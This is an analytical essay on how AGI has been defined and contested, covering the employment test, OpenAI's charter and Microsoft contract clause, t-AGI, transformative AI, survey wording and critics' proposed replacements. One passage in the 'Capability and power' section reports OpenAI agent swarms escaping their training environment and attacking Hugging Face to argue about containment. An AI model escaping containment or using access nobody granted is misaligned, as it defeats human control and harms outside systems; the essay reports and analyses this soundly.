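Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI since the 1960s, proposed the employment test in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Machines pass it by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. In lecture slides that present the test alongside Turing's, his sample jobs include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. These jobs require different abilities, so a machine that programs very well might still be unable to clean a hotel room.

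Nilsson moved from counting the jobs that machines have automated to counting the jobs that they could automate. Elevators show why that was sensible. Most buildings kept employing elevator operators long after elevators could run without them, partly because passengers did not trust automatic elevators. Anyone counting lost jobs would have wrongly concluded that the machines weren't yet good enough. For much the same reason, Morris and colleagues reject definitions that require machines to have replaced workers.

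The change makes the test fairer but harder to apply, because statisticians can count the jobs that have disappeared but not the jobs that could. If a hotel keeps its receptionist, someone has to arrange a trial to find out whether a machine could have done the job, and decide how long the trial lasts, how much help the machine gets and how many mistakes are acceptable. Employers face the same questions when they take someone on probation, so the difficulty is manageable for one job. Running trials for thousands of jobs would be much harder, so people would probably test a sample and disagree about the rest.

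A high score on the employment test also might not show generality, because engineers could in principle build a separate machine for every occupation. This would be Muehlhauser's Kludge AI on a very large scale. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could be taught a job, but the fraction of jobs that machines can do is the same either way. Examiners could tell the two approaches apart by including jobs the builders had not prepared for.

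### OpenAI's charter

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone applying it has to decide what nearly every term means, even though the definition sounds exact.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a program that only answers questions, however well it answers them. But the phrase doesn't specify how much autonomy is required, and human workers are not fully autonomous either. A junior lawyer, for example, may draft contracts but need a partner's signature on each one.

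The plural "systems" in the charter could mean many copies of one general system or a collection of specialists. If it means specialists, the charter has the same gap as Nilsson's fraction.

"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or what counts as better. Outperforming the best person in each job is a much higher standard than outperforming an ordinary employee. A system might also take most of the translation market by charging a thousandth of a professional's price, even though its translations are slightly worse.

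Whether a system can do "most" work depends on whether work is measured by jobs or by wages. Suppose a town has 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $90,000. The office workers hold 40 percent of the jobs and earn 75 percent of the wages, so a system that can do all of the office work and none of the cleaning is AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs.

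What counts as "economically valuable work" changes over time, partly because of machines. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and machines now outperform people at most of what those farmers did. People don't consider farm machinery a step toward AGI, because workers moved on to other jobs. If "valuable" means whatever people are currently paid for, each success removes some work from the list, and machines could keep improving without ever meeting the definition. The obvious remedy is to fix the list of jobs at a particular date. The phrase also seems to leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, although people find it as demanding as many jobs.

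The charter doesn't exclude physical work, which may be the most important point. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as an AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. Adding "cognitive" removes the need for robots, and the paraphrase lets a system match humans rather than outperform them, as the charter requires. A system could easily satisfy the paraphrase years before it satisfied the original.

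This matters because OpenAI attached a promise to the term. In its charter, OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

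The promise is unusual for a company, and its trigger is more specific than most. But it requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Two people who agree about everything a rival's models will be able to do over the next two years could still disagree about whether the promise applies, because one includes plumbing in "most economically valuable work" and the other doesn't. OpenAI would also be judging whether the rival was safe enough to deserve help, just when OpenAI had the most to lose by helping. A vague trigger makes it easy for a company in that position to conclude that the time has not yet come.

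*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out the ideas that now guide OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but he does not define AGI or repeat the promise to assist a rival. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment than the earlier promise, but it does not depend on anyone recognizing AGI.

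### Measuring work by the time it takes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale based on time. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to recognize objects in pictures and know what happens when someone pushes a string. A 1-minute AGI would also have to answer questions about a short passage. *What is the t-AGI framework?* places supervising a large project and becoming proficient in a new field much further up the scale. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most long projects break down into parts that take less than a year.

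Time is a convenient unit for comparing systems with workers because employers already buy labor by the hour. It also captures how long a system can stay on a task, which lists of abilities can miss. A system might answer any single question about a building project but lose track of the project after two days, as Todd says the models of 2026 did. On Ngo's scale, that system can be well past the one-hour level but still short of the one-week level.

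The scale can also include groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats n experts who work together for time t. Groups matter because people rarely do their most impressive work alone, and one engineer with a year would be a weak opponent compared with a firm of a thousand.

Ngo's definition still relies on "most cognitive tasks", so it keeps some of the charter's vagueness. It also leaves unclear which tasks belong at each point on the scale. If the tasks stay the same and only the experts' time changes, a system that beats experts who have a month will also beat those who have an hour, since extra time shouldn't make experts worse. But Ngo's examples change with t, from trivia questions to large projects. On that reading, a system might beat experts at month-long programming projects but lose to them at naming what is in a photograph. It would then be a 1-month AGI but not a 1-second AGI, although we would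 expect a higher level on a scale to include the lower ones.

*What is the t-AGI framework?* shows how hard the scale is to read. It reports that systems in spring 2025 were thought to be 1-minute AGIs and close to 1-hour AGIs. It then cites the evaluation group METR's finding that t doubles about every seven months, and concludes that 1-hour AGI is a few years away. At that rate, going from a minute to an hour takes nearly six doublings, or about three and a half years, but systems already close to an hour would get there much sooner. METR also measured something narrower than Ngo's t. It estimated how long skilled people take to do the tasks that models complete half the time, and it mostly used software tasks. A model can do well on that measure without beating most experts at most kinds of thinking.

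### Transformative AI

Others define advanced AI by its effect on the economy as a whole. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra made this more measurable in 2020 by tying it to economic growth about ten times faster than today's. A world economy growing 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30 percent a year doubles in less than three.

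Transformative AI differs from AGI, though people often use the terms together. A collection of narrow systems that designed medicines, ran factories and discovered new materials could transform the economy even if none of them were general. A machine as capable as an ordinary person might change the economy very little if running it cost more than hiring a person.

The concept works well for people who mainly want to know how much the world is about to change. It avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and no developer can train a model to do well on the world's growth rate. But the evidence comes late. A government that waited for statisticians to confirm a few years of 30 percent growth would have missed its chance to prepare.

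The outcome also depends on more than AI. Growth that fast would require enormous numbers of chips and power plants, and probably cheap robots, since software can't do physical work by itself. A war or a strict law could delay it by decades. Someone who predicts transformative AI for 2045 might therefore expect AGI in 2030 followed by fifteen years of construction, or no AGI before the 2040s.

### How wording moves the forecasts

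Surveys of AI researchers show how much the choice between two definitions can matter, even when they seem to mean the same thing. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another asked about the full automation of labor, when for any occupation machines "could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people.

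The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Earlier surveys with nearly the same questions had produced similar gaps.

| Year of survey | Researchers | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
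| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first.

Delays in adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because the researchers were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A preference for human priests or jurors shouldn't explain it either, because they were also instructed to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself. But they may have found these instructions hard to follow. People can easily imagine a machine that does "every task" without picturing any of the tasks, but the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking about an operating room may well have made the researchers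 more cautious.

Researchers who were asked for the year by which machines would have a certain chance of success also tended to give earlier dates than those who were asked for the chance of success by a certain year.

The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The 69-year gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts is still instructive, because it is several times larger than the shift that came from a year of rapid progress. The gap came mostly from differences between the questions, but a reader who saw only the headlines "AI to match humans by 2047" and "AI to match humans by 2116" would think the experts had divided into optimists and pessimists.

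People can settle most questions about specific tasks by looking at what AI can do, but they can't settle a question about "every task" that way. The 2016 survey also asked when AI would fold laundry, write high school essays and beat people at the game Angry Birds. When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited those forecasts about six years later, AI had started writing the essays but had not managed the other two. A definition of AGI in terms of work could be easier to check if it named the jobs.

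### The OpenAI and Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make an economic definition of AGI legally binding. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the companies made AGI the limit on how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement from OpenAI's original plan to license "pre-AGI technologies" in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The reasoning seems to have been that investors could profit from ordinary products, but a technology as powerful as AGI should belong to a nonprofit with a duty to humanity.

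The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract uses the charter's definition with one small change. It refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular, which makes it harder to count a collection of specialized systems as AGI. The contract does not clarify anything else that was vague in the charter.

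According to OpenAI's account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board determined when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by deciding that a vague definition had been met. Fortune reported in 2025 that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report, which Willison quotes, drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. OpenAI was losing money at the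 time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence, because a narrow system that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a true AGI might earn very little if OpenAI gave it away or if three competitors had one too. It makes good sense as a contract term, though. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the $92 billion target appeared in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, by which time the company had invested about $13 billion. A test set at about $100 billion would have protected most of the return Microsoft hoped for. The test was still somewhat vague, because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits. As with Nilsson's test, someone had to judge what a machine could do but had not yet done.

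Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The terms also reduced the consequences of the panel's decision for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

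With the panel in place, neither company could decide alone whether AGI had been reached, though OpenAI still had a financial reason to want it verified early and Microsoft to want it verified late. The panel did not make the concept clearer. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies had not said who the experts would be, what criteria they would use or what AGI meant. The Decoder also reports that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier.

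The October agreement also contained a much more exact rule. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Engineers can add up the computation used to train a model while training is still under way, and the companies evidently saw that a rule people must follow from day to day needs something they can measure.

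On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On April 27, they replaced the agreement. The new terms give Microsoft a non-exclusive license through 2032 and require OpenAI to pay a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

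The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says so directly. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI are gone too. These readings are almost certainly right, since the license and the payments now run to fixed dates. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent, Microsoft's license and its share of the revenue no longer depended on whether that was true.

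Something other than the definition's vagueness may have ended the clause. The Decoder cites The Information's report that the companies reopened the contract because OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their agreement. But once they were renegotiating, both had good reason to prefer a date. A company selling shares or building data centers has to estimate its future revenue, which is difficult if a large payment may stop whenever a panel reaches a conclusion about AGI.

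Many vague contract terms work well. People sign agreements that require "reasonable care" because courts have applied the phrase in thousands of disputes, so a lawyer can usually predict how a judge would rule. AGI has no such history, and none can develop, because the trigger can go off only once. The companies relied in turn on one party's judgment, a sum of money, a panel and finally a set date, but none of these made the charter's phrase any clearer. An informal definition seems tolerable in a binding document if the parties trust whoever applies it or if little depends on the answer, and neither condition was met here.

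The trial in Musk's lawsuit shows that a court can sometimes avoid defining AGI. Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, partly by abandoning its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported that AGI was always in the background but the lawyers hardly discussed it directly. The judge told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The jurors had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises about a charity, which they could do without knowing exactly what AGI is.

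### AGI in legislation

Lawmakers have the same problem as the two companies, but they can't renegotiate with everyone a law affects. The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Department of Defense to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes planning for systems that approach or achieve AGI. A rough idea of AGI is enough for this purpose, because the committee has to prepare for such systems, not decide whether a particular one qualifies.

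Laws that impose duties on developers tend to use terms other than AGI. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it describes as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is also informal, and it does not use human competence as a standard. To decide which models face the strictest duties, the act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

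A developer can calculate these figures before a model is finished, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. But the figures are a weak indication of what the model can do, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be more capable than one that was above it a few years earlier. Lawmakers have accepted a poor measure of ability because a company and a regulator will usually calculate it in the same way.

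## The case for dropping the term or the human yardstick

The EU's lawmakers avoided the word AGI by counting arithmetic operations instead, and some people in AI think everyone should drop the word. Some say that people are not general, so a machine that matched them would not be general either. Others think AGI is a bad goal for a research field, or that nothing in particular will happen when someone builds it. Critics often conflate these claims, but it is possible to accept one and reject the rest, and someone who thinks the word is hopeless may still want governments to plan for a machine that matches people.

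### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, criticize the human yardstick in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think people call themselves general by a circular argument, defining generality as the range of things people do and then finding that people cover it. Evolution made humans good at whatever kept them alive, such as walking and recognizing objects. These tasks feel easier to people than chess does, but they are harder for computers.

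Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Because he loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, they conclude that he is not really good at chess, only good for a human. They add that many animals can do things people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

The chess example shows less than critics of the human yardstick think. A program that beats Carlsen outperforms him at one task, which is no evidence of how many tasks he can do. A family doctor is still a generalist even though a heart surgeon knows more about hearts. Echolocation is a better example, since most people can't do it at all, but people built sonar to find submarines, just as they wrote the chess programs. Whether these count as human achievements depends on whether tools count, which is just as hard to settle for people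 as for machines.

In December 2025, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected on social media that this kind of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with the limited time and memory they have, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

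Humans cannot solve most conceivable problems, but the same is true of every brain and computer that could ever exist. If "general" required that ability, nothing would be general, and we could not use the word to distinguish a person from Deep Blue. People normally use the word relative to some range of needs. A general store, for example, is called general because it sells a bit of most things its customers want.

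Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem. For example, suppose a program is given two zeros and has to predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If both continuations count equally, any program's prediction is right half the time. But the theorem gives equal weight to worlds where patterns continue and worlds where they break. In the actual world, patterns continue often enough for one learner to beat another across a great many subjects. Legg and Hutter built this assumption into their formula by giving simple environments more weight. So the theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at most of what people do.

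A related argument is that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each, but this assumes that every task needs its own share. Learning to read, for example, helps with history, cooking and tax forms. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another, but they point out that training on unrelated tasks can also make a system worse at each. They cite AlphaFold, a specialized program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and doubt that one AI should both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

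They may well be right that a specialist will usually beat a generalist of the same size. But they also describe systems that send each problem to a suitable specialized part. AGI could work this way, and a user would see a single machine that handles all the problems.

### The definitions they reject

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to describe something possible, be consistent, and give people a clear way to measure progress. They find that the best-known definitions of AGI and intelligence all fail this test.

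| Definition | Charge | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: do almost any cognitive task people can do | Inconsistent | It leaves out nonhuman and physical tasks |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
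| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent and impossible to assess | It covers only some tasks, and the list of tasks keeps growing |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible | It would take more than finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | The range includes every computable environment |

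The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". It would disappear if Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their standard "educated-adult-level AI" and left the rest of the definition unchanged. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the wording matters when a whole field adopts it as a goal, because researchers who believe that people are general may settle for imitating people. That is a sensible warning about what to aim for, but it does not show a contradiction in a definition that states which abilities it covers.

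The charge of infeasibility seems mistaken. Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, and a system can have a score on it without doing well in every environment. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks, not all of them.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It would have to be able to learn surgery or plumbing, but would not need to know either in advance. They measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's efficiency measure, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

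Taken literally, SAI fails its proposers' own feasibility test. Any careful adult can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no machine can learn to play it better. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" in the definition would fix that. The rest is feasible because the definition covers only human tasks and useful ones, and most of the definitions in the table have a similar limit. The shift from doing tasks to learning them doesn't avoid the No Free Lunch theorem, because that theorem is about learning.

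SAI does better on consistency, because nobody claims that it is general. Still, Goldfeder and colleagues describe it in their abstract as exceeding humans at anything *important* humans can do, while their formal definition covers any task. They also complain that other definitions center on humans, but they define their own by the tasks humans can do and the level humans reach, and the word "superhuman" is itself a comparison with people. Although they drop the term AGI, almost everyone would apply it to a machine that could learn any human job and do it better than people.

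SAI does worst on assessment, where it was supposed to have the advantage. "Speed" could mean hours, examples or attempts. A system that has practiced on similar tasks will also look like a fast learner, and unlike Chollet's formula, a measure of speed alone doesn't correct for that.

Anyone measuring speed of adaptation would also have to decide which harness to use, because the choice affects the result. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels when it used the harness that let it keep its reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored much lower.

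Checking "any task humans can do" would also require the ever-growing list of tests that Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition for requiring. They don't specify the speed at which a system qualifies. They admit they have not precisely defined "utility", and they leave others to choose between economic value, the agreement of society and other standards. By their own criteria, SAI is therefore a little more consistent than AGI but no easier to recognize.

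SAI may also be less neutral about methods than AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI points toward self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, and toward world models, which let a system simulate the results of possible actions. They add that SAI doesn't dictate an architecture. Even so, Goertzel wanted a community around AGI because earlier goals had been tied to somebody's favorite method.

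Goertzel calls the human level an arbitrary point. He is surely right about the machines, since nothing about computing changes when a program becomes as good as a person. But the human level is still a useful reference point for people. They set wages, write exams and design locks on the assumption that nothing around is much cleverer than they are, so they have a reason to care when that stops being true.

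### A bad goal for a research field

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

Several of these problems come from vagueness. People who share a word may think they share a goal, which the paper calls an illusion of consensus. Vagueness also encourages bad science, because a loosely worded claim is hard to refute. For example, the paper cites research that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests much more. Developers take on "generality debt" when they promise a flexible system but put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of its inputs, and whether it has met the task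 before. It also repeats the worry that engineers can't test a system under normal operating conditions if its makers say it will work in any conditions.

The remaining traps concern who chooses research goals and how. Researchers may treat the question of which abilities matter as purely technical, when the answer depends on what people value. A goal may become dominant because of luck or money, as when the AI industry invested in expert systems while deep learning was neglected for decades. AGI research also needs so much computing power that a few companies can set its direction, while universities, other disciplines and the people affected have little say.

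Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI research to have many specific goals, and want more people to help choose them. This might mean spreading computing power over several lines of research instead of using most of it for AGI. If the field must have one overall goal, they would make it "supporting and benefiting human beings".

That goal is vaguer than AGI. Almost any project can claim to benefit people, and OpenAI already describes its mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone, so adopting the goal would not rule out pursuing AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or users, and they think people should settle what counts as the common good through open, democratic argument. They also consider disagreement about privacy and fairness healthy. But if a field can do well with a contested goal as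 long as people argue about it openly, it is not obvious why AGI couldn't be such a goal.

They also consider keeping the term AGI and defining it better, and admit they can't rule out that this would work. They credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps. But they argue that the term has acquired a cultural significance no definition can remove, and that however careful researchers are, others will project utopias and disasters onto it and use those visions to ask for money and power.

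This is probably their best argument, since it doesn't depend on "AGI" being vague. But dropping the word might not help. If companies spent the same sums on "superintelligence", universities would be priced out just as before, and people would soon attach the same hopes and fears to the new word.

A loose goal can also help people work together. "Curing cancer" covers many diseases, and a biologist who studies leukemia may never use the methods of one who studies lung tumors. Each has a much more specific aim from day to day, but both benefit from shared funds, conferences and a cause the public cares about. The term "AGI" once helped AI researchers in a similar way, on a small scale. In the early 2000s most AI research was narrow, and the minority who wanted breadth organized a book, a workshop and a conference around Legg's phrase, which made the field more diverse at the time.

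Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that agreement on a single goal can be crucial, as in the response to climate change, but they object to assuming that AI research needs one. This is a good argument against making AGI the field's single goal, but it gives much less reason to stop anyone from pursuing it.

### An event nobody could point to

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection. Unlike the atomic bomb, they expect AGI to have no clear point at which it has been achieved and no immediate effect. A nuclear explosion proved that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war almost immediately.

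They were writing in May 2025, after OpenAI released o3, a model that had learned to search the web and use other software as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others thought it barely improved on earlier models. Both sides could use o3 and still disagreed, so "we'll know it when we see it" had already failed as a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups. Some are based on a system's effects on the world, which people can only judge afterwards. OpenAI's charter falls in this group, they argue, because whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether anyone allows it to run large experiments on patients. Other definitions are based on a system's internal workings, which are hard to observe. Most are based on behavior in tests. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about machines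 reaching parity with humans uses exam questions in math, physics and computer science. Developers can train a system to answer such questions without making it useful for much else.

They also expect the effects of AGI to be slow. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, since companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. If AI spreads at that pace, a country that builds AGI a few months before its rival gains very little, and the advantage goes to whichever country uses it better. The managers of a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would also not know when they had finished.

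Their claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses was too strong when they made it, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on such a declaration until April 2026.

People can plan for something that has no exact date. Children don't become adults on a particular day, but parents who don't prepare for it are making a mistake. The lack of a sharp threshold shows that a declaration of AGI is not worth waiting for, but it doesn't show that the change will be small or slow. Narayanan and Kapoor base that claim on their history of earlier technologies. They admit that self-improving AI could be an exception and want early warning of it, but they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

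### Capability and power

Their argument about safety rests on a distinction between capability, which is how well a system solves tasks, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They think people decide how much power a system gets. In their view, developers can keep AI as a tool under human supervision however capable it becomes, so no level of ability makes losing control inevitable.

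The distinction is useful, but a capable system can sometimes get power that nobody gave it. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that in the summer of 2026, unreleased models formed swarms of hundreds of agents, broke out of their closed training environment, and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Information Age identifies them as OpenAI's agents. Their skill at hacking got them access to another company's systems, which OpenAI had not decided to give them. Better containment might have stopped them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say, but containment gets harder as systems get better at escaping.

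The same episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's larger point. The dangerous ability was hacking, and people could see that without knowing whether the agents were generally intelligent. OpenAI likewise didn't have to decide whether Astra was AGI before rating the model's cybersecurity skills "critical" at release and, according to Business Standard, restricting the most dangerous ones to a small group of vetted users.

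### "Powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drops the term AGI but keeps the milestone. He calls the term imprecise and says it has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a model could do anything a person can do through a computer, better than the most capable humans, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, working separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

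Amodei asks what could happen in fields such as medicine in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In January 2026, he used the same definition again in *The Adolescence of Technology* to discuss the dangers. He asks readers to imagine a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, will appear somewhere in the world around 2027.

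His definition is more exact than most informal ones about speed, the number of copies and the length of tasks. A brilliant model that needed an entire data center to run one copy would not qualify, which makes sense if the concern is what many copies could do. But "most relevant fields" is about as vague as "a wide range of tasks", and a model could meet one part of the definition and not another. The definition mentions proving unsolved theorems and writing "extremely good novels". Models now solve math problems that stood open for a century, but readers may disagree for years about whether a model's novels are extremely good. His definition also sets a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

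Narayanan and Kapoor object that Amodei mixes capability with power, because his list includes ordering materials and giving directions to people. He does mix them, but that seems right for planning, because a security adviser would want to know what the 50 million geniuses in his scenario could gain access to as well as how clever they were.

Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about speed, and no definition will settle that. He accepts many of the obstacles they describe, including slow experiments, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these obstacles to limit the pace of change for decades.

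### Altman's changing view of the word

Sam Altman has gone from promising AGI to rejecting the term. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. The same month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale, and said that some people would call each level AGI.

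When CNBC asked Sam Altman about GPT-5 in August 2025, he said that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI … is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reports that by December he was suggesting AGI might already have passed. In an interview that Sources' *Trailer* advertised for September 1, 2026, he called the term very poorly defined at best and "an irrelevant marketing term". Asked what a declaration of AGI would mean, he said it wouldn't matter.

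Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The technology writer M.G. Siegler reports that when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he agreed with Altman's description, but said the word was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

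Altman's change of tone is weak evidence that the concept is useless, because in January 2025 he apparently thought both that the term was sloppy and that AGI was close. His company also gets attention from the term while he avoids having to defend any particular meaning.

Altman says that people at OpenAI now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". A ramp has no threshold, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view quite well. But superintelligence, like SAI and powerful AI, is still a comparison with people. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, discussing OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", asked which humans it meant, at what tasks and with what tools. Her questions apply to all of these substitutes. They matter a good deal while AI is still moving up the ramp, but less once a machine far outdoes everyone at nearly everything, because it would then surpass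 whichever people it was compared with.

A cybersecurity rating avoids most of these difficulties, but only because it covers one kind of ability. Anyone who wants to discuss a machine's abilities as a whole still needs a term for them, and nobody has yet proposed one that is clearer than AGI and doesn't compare machines with people.

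## Whether "human level" names a single standard

Nearly every definition of AGI, and nearly every replacement critics have proposed, compares machines with people. Anyone who wants to measure AGI needs that comparison to give one answer, because a passing mark is of little use if an equally reasonable reading of it reverses the result. People who leave the definition informal need only that most people would sort most systems the same way.

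Anyone who applies "human level" has to decide which people to compare a machine with, on which tasks, how many of those tasks it must pass, and with what tools, in how much time and at what cost. Majumdar argues that because people differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, "human level" is a sociological comparison that can't serve as a definition. That seems too strong. Children also differ, but a doctor can say that a child is tall for her age because doctors have agreed on which children to measure. AI researchers have no such agreement, so it matters whether different reasonable choices give the same answer about a given machine.

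### One system and ten professions

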